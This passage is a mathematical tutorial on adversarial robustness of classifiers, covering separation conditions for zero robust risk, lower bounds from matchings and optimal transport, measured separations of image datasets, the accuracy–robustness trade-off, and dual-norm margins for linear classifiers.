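Zero robust risk does not constrain h outside the balls. In the four-point example with r = 0.2, the balls cover [−0.2, 0.6] and [0.8, 1.5]. A classifier that is negative on the first interval and positive on the second has zero robust risk however it labels points between 0.6 and 0.8, below −0.2 or above 1.5. For instance, it may label every point above 1.5 negative, although the nearest inputs are all positive.

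### The separation theorem

The separation s of a distribution is the greatest lower bound of the distances between points of X₊ and points of X₋. In a normed space, whether some function has zero robust risk depends on s.

| Separation | Open balls of radius r | Closed balls of radius r |
|---|---|---|
| s < 2r | impossible | impossible |
| s = 2r | possible | depends on the inputs exactly 2r from the other class |
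| s > 2r | possible | possible |

Pydi and Jog remark that zero risk requires a separation of at least 2r. To prove it, suppose that R(h) = 0 and that some x in X₊ and x′ in X₋ are less than 2r apart. Their midpoint z = (x + x′)/2 satisfies

‖x − z‖ = ‖x′ − z‖ = ‖x − x′‖/2 < r,

so z lies in the open balls around both. By the result on supports, h labels z both positive and negative, which is a contradiction. The proof covers closed balls too, because a classifier with zero risk for closed balls also has zero risk for the smaller open balls.

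Conversely, suppose that s > 2r and give every point the label of the closer class. Let dist(z, X₊) be the greatest lower bound of the distances from z to points of X₊, and define dist(z, X₋) similarly. If the adversary moves a point x of X₊ to z, at distance at most r, then dist(z, X₊) ≤ r. The distance from x to X₋ is at least s, and the move reduces it by at most r, so dist(z, X₋) ≥ s − r > r. Therefore z is still closer to X₊ and gets the same label as x. The same argument works for X₋, so the classifier has zero robust risk. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so this half of the theorem holds in every metric space.

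Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, express the same classifier as the sign of a score:

f(x) = [dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)] / (2r).

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. Each of the two distances has Lipschitz constant 1, so their difference has constant 2, and f has constant 2/(2r) = 1/r. A move of length r therefore changes f by at most 1. On the data, f is at least s/(2r) for positive inputs and at most −s/(2r) for negative ones. If s > 2r, f is above 1 on the positive inputs and below −1 on the negative ones, so the adversary cannot change its sign.

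In the four-point example, s = 0.6. With r = 0.2, the score is −1.5 at the input 0.4 and 1.5 at the input 1.0. Moving the input from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the score to −0.5, which is still negative. The score crosses zero at 0.7, so the classifier is the threshold we already know has zero robust risk.

For more than two classes, Yang and colleagues divide the distance to each class by r and choose the class with the smallest result. They measure separations well above 2r in four image datasets and use the theorem to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They also give examples of neural networks that come close to such a classifier on some of these datasets.

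The theorem guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but a learner still has to find one. The theorem's classifier uses distances to the supports, which the learner does not know. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is similar but can give different labels on a finite sample. Suppose that the negative inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, the positive inputs fill the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, and r = 0.2. The theorem's classifier changes its label at 1.25 and has zero robust risk. If the largest negative in the sample is 0.6 and the smallest positive is 1.5, the nearest-neighbour rule changes its label at 1.05. The adversary can then move the negative input 0.95 to 1.15 and cause an error.

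### When the separation is exactly 2r

In the four-point example, raising the radius to 0.3 makes s equal to 2r. The closed balls around 0.4 and 1.0 then touch at 0.7, so zero robust risk is impossible. With open balls, the adversary can move either input arbitrarily close to 0.7 but not onto it, so the threshold t = 0.7 has zero robust risk.

Some authors use a third definition, partly to avoid the measurability problem. They count an input as a failure if its distance to the wrongly labelled region is at most r, even if no wrongly labelled point is that close. Pydi and Jog point out that this lets the adversary exceed its budget. With t = 0.7, the input 1.0 lies at distance 0.3 from the region below 0.7, but the adversary cannot reach any point of that region within a distance of 0.3. The three definitions give the same classifier three different risks:

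| Definition, with t = 0.7 and r = 0.3 | Inputs that fail | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open balls | none | 0 |
| Closed balls | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| Distance to the wrong region at most r | 0.4 and 1.0 | 1/2 |

For open balls, s = 2r is always enough for zero robust risk. If the adversary moves x in X₊ to z with d(x, z) < r, then dist(z, X₊) < r and dist(z, X₋) ≥ 2r − d(x, z) > r, so z is strictly closer to X₊ than to X₋. Therefore, in a normed space, zero robust risk for open balls is possible exactly when s ≥ 2r.

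For closed balls, a point z may lie at distance exactly r from both classes, and the classifier has to break the tie. If it always answers "positive" in a tie, it succeeds on every positive input and can fail only on negative inputs at distance exactly 2r from X₊. If those negative inputs have probability zero, the robust risk is zero. By symmetry, always answering "negative" in a tie gives zero robust risk if the positive inputs at distance exactly 2r from X₋ have probability zero, so only one of the two conditions needs to hold.

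The difference between attaining zero robust risk and approaching it matters here too. Let r = 0.3, put half the probability on the negative input 0.4, and spread the other half evenly over positive inputs from 1.0 to 1.3. The inputs 0.4 and 1.0 can both be perturbed to 0.7, but 1.0 has probability zero, so a classifier that is positive strictly above 0.7 has zero robust risk. The threshold classifiers defined earlier are positive at t and above, so t = 0.7 fails on the input 0.4. A slightly higher threshold 0.7 + η is robustly correct on 0.4 but fails on the positive inputs below 1.0 + η, which have probability η/0.6. The infimum of the robust risk over the thresholds is therefore zero, but no threshold attains it.

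The theorem in Yang and colleagues needs an extra condition for this case. They call data r-separated when s is at least 2r, including when s equals 2r, and conclude that their classifier has no robust errors at radius r. Their proof allows moves of length exactly r and shows only that, after the move, the distance to any wrong class is at least the distance to the right one. These distances can be equal, and the four-point example at r = 0.3 shows that no tie-breaking rule can then be correct for both inputs. The theorem is correct if we require s > 2r, use open balls, or assume that the touching inputs of one class have probability zero. With several classes, it is simplest to assume that all touching inputs have probability zero. This correction does not affect their conclusions about image datasets, where the measured separations are well above 2r.

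A further restriction applies to functions that must output the label as a number. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) consider neural networks whose output equals the label everywhere in an open ball around each training example. They note that no continuous function can do this when the radius is exactly half the separation. Two balls with different labels then share an edge point, where continuity would require the output to equal both labels. A classifier that takes the sign of a continuous score is not subject to this restriction. In the four-point example at r = 0.3, the score f is continuous, negative just below 0.7 and positive just above it.

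### Spaces without midpoints

The proof that s must be at least 2r used the midpoint of two inputs, which the adversary must be able to reach from both. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, defines a space as having the midpoint property if for every x and x′ it contains a point z with d(x, z) = d(x′, z) = d(x, x′)/2. Normed spaces have this property, and so do their convex subsets, such as the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

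Pydi and Jog state the 2r requirement in a setting that includes spaces without midpoints, where it can fail. For example, a space might contain only two points, a negative point a and a positive point b, at distance 1. At r = 0.7 each ball contains only its own centre, so the classifier that labels both points correctly has zero robust risk. Yet s = 1, less than 2r = 1.4. The requirement can also fail when an adversary may replace a word only with another word from a dictionary, because two words may be close in spelling with no dictionary word between them.

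In every metric space, zero risk requires the weaker condition that s be at least r. If x in X₊ and x′ in X₋ are less than r apart, then x′ lies in the open ball around x as well as in its own, so h would have to give x′ both labels. We cannot strengthen this condition in general, because zero risk is possible in the two-point example at every radius below 1. When s is between r and 2r, we have to check whether the perturbation sets overlap.

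Digital images and bit strings do not have exact midpoints either, but for whole-number radii an approximate midpoint is enough. If two bit strings differ in at most 2r positions, flipping half of them, rounded down if necessary, gives a string within r flips of both. So closed balls of radius r overlap exactly when the distance between their centers is at most 2r, and if every input has positive probability, zero robust risk requires s ≥ 2r + 1. The same argument works for images with whole-number pixel values in the ℓ∞ norm. At a radius of 8 steps out of 255, any two images with different labels must differ by at least 17 steps in some pixel.

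### When the risk is small but not zero

A few inputs close to the other class make s small and zero risk impossible, even if all the other inputs are far apart. Leaving measurability aside, a function with robust risk at most δ exists exactly when we can discard labelled inputs of total probability at most δ so that no remaining positive input's perturbation set overlaps that of a remaining negative input. Given such a function, we can discard every input whose perturbation set contains a point that the function mislabels. Conversely, once the sets no longer overlap, we can label every point in the remaining positive inputs' perturbation sets "positive" and all other points "negative".

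*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a version of this condition for a finite dataset and a given classifier. It requires a group of inputs from each class. Together, the groups must contain at least 1 − δ of the data, and the classifier must give the right label to every point within r of any input in them. This is close to the definition of robust risk, because the groups can contain only inputs on which the classifier is robustly correct.

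Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, derive a different kind of consequence, about volume. They assume that the inputs lie in the ℓ₂ ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, at least r from its surface. If a classifier has robust risk at most δ, they show, then for at least one class there is a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of that class and has volume

Vol(S) ≤ C · e^(−nr),

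where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. They call such a class concentrated. If there are K equally common classes, every class satisfies a bound of this form with Kδ in place of δ. When δ = 0, each class lies entirely in such a set, apart from inputs of total probability zero.

The proof has three steps. The robust risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts that class, and let S be the part of A that lies at least r inside its boundary. The classifier succeeds only on inputs in S, so S contains at least 1 − δ of the class. Finally, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds from below the volume that a set gains when we expand it, gives

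Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + r · Vol(B)^(1/n),

where B is the whole ball of radius 1. Since Vol(B) ≥ Vol(A), it follows that Vol(S) ≤ (1 − r)^n · Vol(A) ≤ e^(−nr) · Vol(A). With n = 3,072 and r = 0.01, the set S occupies at most about 4 × 10^(−14) of A.

In high dimensions, a small volume like this is a weak sign of structure. The setting already keeps every input at least r from the surface of B, so all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − r, whose volume is (1 − r)^n times that of B. This exponentially small factor is there before we assume anything about a classifier. Assuming a robust classifier only replaces Vol(B) with Vol(A) in the bound, which adds a factor of one half if two classes divide the ball equally. Pal and colleagues note that the bound is not very informative when C is large. If 95% of the inputs are dogs and 5% are cats, the classifier that always answers "dog" has a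 robust risk of 5% at any radius, however widely the dogs are spread.

Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes may concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore prove a partial converse under a stronger condition. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust risk at most δ + γ. It predicts k at points that are within r of Sₖ but not within r of any other class's set, and its predictions elsewhere can be arbitrary. If an input of class k lies in Sₖ and is more than 2r from the other sets, moving it by at most r keeps it within r of Sₖ and more than r from the others, so the prediction is still k. The remaining inputs make up at most δ + γ of the class.

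This argument depends only on the distance between the sets, not on their volume. When δ = γ = 0 and the sets are the supports, the condition is that almost no input lies within 2r of the other class. This again holds when s > 2r, and also when s = 2r if the touching inputs have probability zero.

Some classifier can have a small robust risk even when none has zero robust risk. In one example, the data lie in the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, with one class uniform on a thin slab around x₁ = 0 and the other uniform on a thin slab around x₂ = 0. The slabs cross, so s = 0 and no classifier has zero ordinary risk, let alone zero robust risk. But if each slab is 0.02 thick and r = 0.01, only 3% of each class lies within 2r of the other slab, so some classifier has a robust risk of at most 3%.

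One explanation for why earlier impossibility theorems do not rule out robust image classifiers is that image data are concentrated. On a high-dimensional sphere, one such theorem shows that every classifier is vulnerable on most inputs of some class, but the bound weakens as that class's highest density grows. In a counterexample, one class lies within distance 0.1 of a pole and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density rises without limit towards the pole, so the theorem's bound guarantees nothing. Zero robust risk is impossible because the classes touch, but in 100 dimensions at r = 0.01 a simple half-space classifier fails on only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second. Its robust risk is about 5% if the classes are equally common.

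Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, extend both directions. They rename the property "localization" because "concentration of measure" already has another meaning in probability theory. The partial converse now holds for any distance. The necessary condition now covers an adversary who may change up to k pixels to any values between 0 and 1. The volume bound becomes e^(−k²/n) / (1 − Vol(A)), and the inputs no longer have to stay away from the boundary. The bound is weak for small k. On MNIST, where n = 784, if A fills half the cube, then S has volume at most 1/2 because it is part of A, and the bound improves on this only when the adversary can change 33 pixels or more.

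Neither direction is easy to apply to a dataset. Any finite set of points has volume zero, so a sample always looks concentrated, and the sets Sₖ of the true distribution are unknown. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, make this objection and work out the case where each class has a Gaussian distribution. They take Sₖ to be an ellipsoid around the mean of the class, so that its volume and the probability inside it follow from the mean and the covariance matrix. (Their published condition on δ has its inequality reversed: δ must be at least the probability outside the ellipsoid, not at most.)

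If Gaussian classes have nonzero variance in every direction, the support of each class is the whole space, so s = 0 and zero robust risk is impossible at every radius. The lowest robust risk can still be very small. For example, suppose two equally common classes in one dimension have means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 0.25, and let r = 0.2. A classifier with its threshold at 0 fails only on inputs that lie at least 3.2 standard deviations from their class mean in the direction of the other class, so its robust risk is about 0.07%.

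## Testing whether a dataset allows zero robust risk

By the separation theorem, some function has zero robust risk whenever differently labelled inputs are more than 2r apart. We don't know the supports of the two classes, but we can measure distances within a dataset:

1. Choose the norm and the radius r before looking at any results.
2. For each input, find the nearest input with a different label.
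3. Compare that distance with 2r. If every distance is larger, some function has zero robust risk on the dataset.
4. Wherever a distance is 2r or less, look at both inputs. They may be copies of one image with different labels, or one of the labels may be wrong.

The search in step 2 should be exact, because an approximate search can miss the nearest neighbour and overstate the separation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means comparing about 1.1 billion pairs.

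### Measured separations

Yang and colleagues ran this test in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of the classes of the larger ImageNet collection). On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest distances between differently labelled images were:

| Dataset | Usual radius r | 2r | Within the training set | From test to training images | Within the training set, random labels |
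|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

All four datasets pass with their original labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart (54 steps out of 255), while the test requires more than 0.062. SVHN comes closest to failing, since conflicts would appear at a radius of 12 steps and the usual radius is 8. The table does not compare test images with each other, so it does not rule out conflicts between them.

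One SVHN image appears twice among the 73,257 training examples, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. With both copies present, the separation is zero, and no function can label every image correctly, even without perturbations. Yang and colleagues computed the SVHN figures after removing both copies and a third image they call highly noisy. Their appendix also shows a very close pair labelled 5 and 1, where the 1 is clearly a mistake. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed two noisy images and three duplicated images that were each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

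These deletions are reasonable, but they change the claim to one about a process without labelling mistakes. The process that produced the dataset includes such mistakes, so zero robust risk is impossible for it. The difference is small in SVHN, where a function that is robustly correct on all the remaining examples fails on at most three of the 73,257, or 0.004%.

A pass is also weak evidence about the labels. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 still passed, because the images are far apart whatever their labels. Some function therefore has zero robust risk on those images even with random labels. The separation is partly due to the norm, since two CIFAR-10 images conflict at a radius of 8/255 only if all 3,072 of their values agree to within 16 steps.

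### The fewest errors when conflicts exist

If a dataset fails the test, the separation s alone does not show how serious the failure is, because a single mislabelled image can produce the same s as ten thousand conflicts. With two classes, however, we can compute the lowest robust risk any classifier can have on the sample.

The conflict graph has one vertex for each input and an edge between two differently labelled inputs whenever their perturbation sets share a point. Suppose the negative inputs are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the positive inputs are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, and r = 0.3. Differently labelled inputs conflict if they are at most 0.6 apart, so 0.5 conflicts with 1.0, and 0.9 conflicts with both 1.0 and 1.4.

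A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one endpoint of every edge. The inputs on which a classifier incurs robust loss form a vertex cover, because the classifier fails on at least one input in each conflicting pair. Conversely, if we discard the inputs in a vertex cover, no conflicts remain, so some classifier is robustly correct on the rest. The minimum number of errors therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

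In the example, 0.9 and 1.0 form a vertex cover, and the threshold 0.95 fails on exactly these two inputs. No classifier does better, because the edges 0.5–1.0 and 0.9–1.4 form a matching (a set of edges with no vertex in common), and every classifier fails on at least one endpoint of each edge. The lowest robust risk is therefore 2/6 = 1/3, even though the threshold 0.95 has zero ordinary risk.

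To get the full bound, we need the largest matching. If we start with the closest pair, 0.9 and 1.0, we can't add another edge, and we can prove only one error. By the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size when every edge joins a point in one group to a point in the other, as it does here.

To prove this, we take a largest matching and follow paths from the unmatched negative inputs. Each path alternates between going to a positive input along an edge outside the matching and returning to a negative input along an edge in it. We define C as the set of positive inputs these paths reach and negative inputs they do not reach.

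- C is a vertex cover, because if the paths reach a negative input, they also reach every positive input that conflicts with it.
- Every member of C is an end of a matching edge. An unreached negative input must have a match, since the paths start from all those without one. If a reached positive input had no match, we could enlarge the matching by swapping the edges along its path.
- No matching edge has both ends in C, because a path that reaches its positive end continues to its negative end.

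So C has at most as many vertices as the matching has edges. No vertex cover can have fewer vertices than that, because each matching edge needs a separate vertex in the cover.

### The optimal-transport form and results on images

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this calculation from samples to distributions. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Suppose the two classes are equally common. A coupling pairs the positive inputs with the negative inputs so that each class is used up exactly. A pair costs 0 if its perturbation sets share a point and 1 if they do not. If D is the lowest expected cost of any coupling, then

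lowest robust risk = (1 − D)/2.

In the six-point example, the best coupling contains two conflicting pairs and joins 0 to 2.0 at a cost of 1. So D = 1/3, and the lowest robust risk is again 1/3. If there are no conflicts, D = 1 and the lowest risk is zero. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof for classifiers whose positive region is a closed set in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

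Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for image datasets by taking 2,000 training images from each of two classes, marking every pair more than 2r apart, and running a standard assignment algorithm. They used classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound was zero at almost every radius they tried. On CIFAR-10 it became positive only above a radius of 0.2, or 51/255, while defences at the time worked only up to 0.1. At a radius of 0.5, the lowest possible risk is 1/2, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

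In the ℓ2 experiments, robustly trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the radius. Training stopped converging above radii of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The networks may fall short of what is possible, or a bound computed from 4,000 images may be far too low for the population.

Pydi and Jog found that the lowest robust risk for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5) stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255. Over all ten classes, the closest pair in the table above conflicts at 27/255, so testing one pair of classes can miss conflicts elsewhere in a dataset.

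### More than two classes

The test for zero robust risk is the same with more than two classes. Some function has zero robust risk on a sample exactly when no two differently labelled inputs conflict. If some inputs do conflict, the lowest robust risk is harder to compute than with two classes, because the edges between conflicting inputs no longer run between only two groups.

Suppose three inputs with three different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and let r = 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Each pair of perturbation sets overlaps, so a classifier can be robustly correct on only one input, and its robust risk is at least 2/3. The largest matching has one edge, so it gives a lower bound of only 1/3.

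A classifier that outputs probabilities can achieve a lower risk here. The centre of the triangle is about 1.097 from each corner, so the adversary cannot move all three inputs to one point. Wherever two perturbation sets overlap, the classifier can give each of the two labels probability 1/2. The correct label then has probability at least 1/2 throughout every set, and the risk is 1/2. At r = 1.1 the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre, where the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, so the lowest risk is again 2/3.

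*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends earlier work on inputs with overlapping perturbation sets to other losses. Let ψ(x) be the smallest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of x anywhere in the perturbation set U(x). If the perturbation sets of several inputs from different classes share a point, their values of ψ add up to at most 1. Under these constraints, the lowest robust risk is the smallest possible average of 1 − ψ(x). For cross-entropy, which most networks minimize in training, the lowest value is the smallest possible average of −log ψ(x).

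For a single conflicting pair, the lowest possible average is 0.5 for robust risk and 0.69 for cross-entropy. Because −log ψ is at least 1 − ψ, the lower bound on robust risk also holds for cross-entropy, but it is weaker. Both averages are zero exactly when ψ = 1 for every input, which is possible only if the sample has no conflicts, so the choice of loss doesn't affect whether a sample allows an average of zero.

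The number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the groups, but ignoring large groups gives a valid lower bound. In a small test with 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, García Trillos and García Trillos compared groups of at most two with groups of at most three. Allowing groups of three raised the bound, but made little difference at small radii. Groups are easy to find in the ℓ∞ norm, because boxes with parallel sides share a common point whenever every pair overlaps.

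### From the sample to the population

One conflict in a sample is enough to rule out zero robust risk for the distribution that produced it, because a robustly realizable distribution produces conflicts with probability zero. The lowest risk on a sample also gives a lower bound for the population. On average it is no higher than the lowest population risk, and replacing one of the m examples changes it by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

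lowest population risk ≥ lowest sample risk − √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points. If the lowest robust risk on the sample is 5%, that is good evidence that the lowest robust risk on the population is at least 3.5%.

A sample without conflicts is much weaker evidence. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides its label. Every classifier is wrong half the time, so the lowest robust risk is 1/2. But at r = 8/255, two images conflict only if every pair of corresponding values differs by at most 16/255. The probability is about 0.12 for one pair and less than 10^(−2800) for all 3,072. A sample of 50,000 images would almost certainly contain no conflicts, so the matching bound would be zero.

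Pydi and Jog warn that the lowest robust risk for the true distribution may be positive at large radii even if it is zero on the sample. They computed bounds after replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. When the standard deviation is half the average distance between images of the two classes, every classifier has a robust risk of at least 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, whereas the bound at this radius is zero without this replacement.

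Much of that 0.25 comes from the noise. For two clouds at the average distance, the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time even without an adversary. The 0.25 figure applies only to noisy test images, though Pydi and Jog present it as a limit on any algorithm trained with such noise. A classifier trained on noisy images could do better on clean photographs.

More data helps slowly when the input has many dimensions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) bounds how much worse the best robust classifier for a sample of m examples is on the population than the best classifier overall. For n of 3 or more, the bound shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/n), where n is the input dimension. With n = 3,072, halving the bound takes about 10^925 times as many examples. If the data effectively have only 20 dimensions, it takes about a million times as many. The true error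 may be much smaller than the bound. The bound also assumes an adversary whose penalty increases smoothly with distance, instead of one with a fixed radius.

Kim and Kwon avoid a fixed radius because the lowest risk can then jump when the inputs move only slightly. In their example, three equally likely inputs with different labels lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and r = 1. The adversary can move all three inputs to the origin, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third input is slightly further left, the adversary can move only the first two to the same point, and the lowest risk falls to 1/3. Repeating the calculation at slightly smaller and larger radii is therefore worthwhile when many pairs in a dataset are almost exactly 2r apart.

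### Is there an inherent trade-off with accuracy?

Robust training usually makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that this conflict may be inherent, and constructed a distribution on which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the first feature of each input is the label, 1 or −1, flipped with a small probability. The other features are Gaussian, with mean a for positive inputs and −a for negative ones.

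For example, suppose the flip probability is 5% and there are 1,000 Gaussian features with a = 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each Gaussian feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average is correct 99.9% of the time.

An adversary that can change every feature by up to 0.2 cannot reverse the sign of the first feature, but for positive inputs it can shift the mean of every Gaussian feature from 0.1 to −0.1. If we ignore the small changes it could also make to the first feature, altered positive inputs with a correct first feature then have the same distribution as unaltered negative inputs with a flipped one. To get an ordinary error rate below 5%, a classifier has to label some of the flipped inputs correctly. It then mislabels the altered inputs that look the same, which are 19 times as common. Its robust accuracy is therefore at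 most 19 times its ordinary error rate, so a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 0.1% has a robust accuracy of at most 1.9%.

The two classes in this distribution overlap completely, because the Gaussian features can take any value and the first feature takes both values in both classes. So s = 0, but the separation theorem requires classes at least 2r apart.

Yang and colleagues base their reply on this difference. They measured image datasets and found them separated, so they conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the result of Tsipras and colleagues requires a radius of at least 2a, while the usual radii for images are far below half the measured separation. They also trained networks with access to the test images to show that networks can represent suitable classifiers. On CIFAR-10, such a network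 reached 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack.

This reply is weak because it compares a distribution with samples. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the distribution in the example, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 3.3 apart, roughly eight times the required 2r = 0.4. In CIFAR-10 the ratio is 3.4. The sample would therefore pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though the lowest robust risk for the distribution is 5%. The adversary can shift all the Gaussian means to zero, so only the first feature still helps predict the label. The argument about radii fails in the same way, since r = 0.2 equals 2a and is also far below half of 3.3.

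The other evidence has the same limitation. Training a network on the test images shows that a network can fit those images, but it doesn't show that the network would be robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues also cite bounds of zero from optimal transport, but these bounds are zero whenever the sample has no conflicts, so they add no independent evidence.

A trade-off can also be partial. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the best classifier for two Gaussian classes exactly. If the adversary's norm matches the shape of the Gaussians, the same classifier is best at every radius. With an ℓ∞ adversary and independent features of equal variance, the best classifier changes with the radius, because the adversary can erase every feature whose mean is at most r. Suppose one feature has mean ±1, a hundred others have mean ±0.2, and all have standard deviation 1:

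| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Robust risk at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary (uses all features) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best at r = 0.2 (uses only the strong feature) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

These classes also overlap, so the calculation does not show that a similar choice is necessary for photographs. But it shows that the answer depends on how much of the population lies near another class, and distances within a sample may not reveal this.

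### Images that people find ambiguous

Human labels can show that a radius is too large even when the distances between images do not. The MNIST training images pass the separation test at a radius of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 training images pass at every radius below 27/255. But Tramèr and colleagues report that changes of 0.3 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10 can alter the labels people give. The largest radius that the sample allows is therefore too large for both datasets.

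Even at much smaller radii, some photographs may be ambiguous with little or no alteration. Restricted ImageNet, for example, contains duplicate images labelled both "cat" and "dog". To measure how common such cases are, one could alter a random sample of images within the radius, show them to several people who have not seen the originals, and count how often the majority rejects the original label. This count would give only a lower estimate, because better-chosen alterations could change more labels. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, alterations made by hand changed people's labels more than twice as often as automated ones.

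## Checking whether the hypothesis class contains a zero-risk classifier

If a dataset passes the separation test, some function has zero robust risk on it, but the hypothesis class may not contain that function. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels negative, positive and negative, and let r = 0.2. Neighbouring inputs are 1 apart, which is more than 2r = 0.4, and the function that is positive only between 0.5 and 1.5 has zero robust risk. But a threshold classifier that labels 1 positive also labels 2 positive, so every threshold classifier gets at least one of the three inputs wrong. If the inputs are equally likely, the lowest robust risk in the class is 1/3. Moving the inputs farther apart, to 0, 100 and 200, does not lower it.

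The check is easy for thresholds. Every negative must lie below every positive, with a gap of more than 2r between them. Linear classifiers also have an exact test. Neural networks have no comparable formula, and the known theorems give only a network size that is necessary or one that is sufficient.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant b, and it labels x positive if w·x + b ≥ 0. Write the labels as y = 1 and y = −1, so that a positive value of y(w·x + b) means that the classifier is right. If the adversary adds a vector v to the input, this value changes by y(w·v). The most that a move of length r can take away is r‖w‖∗, where

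‖w‖∗ = the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

This quantity is the dual norm of w. The classifier therefore has zero robust loss on (x, y) when

y(w·x + b) > r‖w‖∗.

If the two sides are equal, the adversary can move the input exactly onto the boundary. The boundary counts as positive, so a positive input still passes but a negative one fails.

The dual norm depends on which perturbations the adversary can make. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every coordinate by r at once, so the losses add up and the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. An ℓ1 adversary can move the coordinates by a total of r and does the most damage by moving only the one with the largest weight in absolute value, so the dual norm is the largest |wᵢ|. The Euclidean norm is its own dual because the most damaging perturbation is parallel to w. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Sample Complexity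 of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) calls a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust risk on it.

The distance from a correctly classified x to the boundary, measured in the adversary's norm, is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗. A linear classifier's margin on a dataset is the smallest of these distances, and it has to exceed r.

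Take a negative input at (0, 0) and a positive input at (2, 1), and let the adversary move each coordinate by up to 0.9. For each direction w, the best boundary lies halfway between the two inputs:

| Weight vector w | Euclidean margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.12 | 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The direction (2, 1) points from one input to the other and is the best choice for Euclidean balls, but its ℓ∞ margin is below 0.9. The adversary can move (0, 0) across the boundary 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 to (0.9, 0.9), where 2x₁ + x₂ is 2.7. The classifier with direction (1, 0) has its boundary at x₁ = 1. The adversary can raise the negative input's first coordinate only to 0.9 and lower the positive input's only to 1.1, so this classifier has zero robust loss on both.

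The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose a negative and a positive input differ by 1 in one coordinate and by 0.1 in each of a hundred others. The linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin has an ℓ∞ margin of 1/11 ≈ 0.09, while the classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.5. A standard support vector machine, which maximizes the Euclidean margin, can therefore fail to find a linear classifier that is robust in the ℓ∞ norm.

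The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its inputs. When the perturbation sets are closed balls of radius r, a linear classifier with zero robust loss on a finite dataset exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two classes are more than 2r apart.

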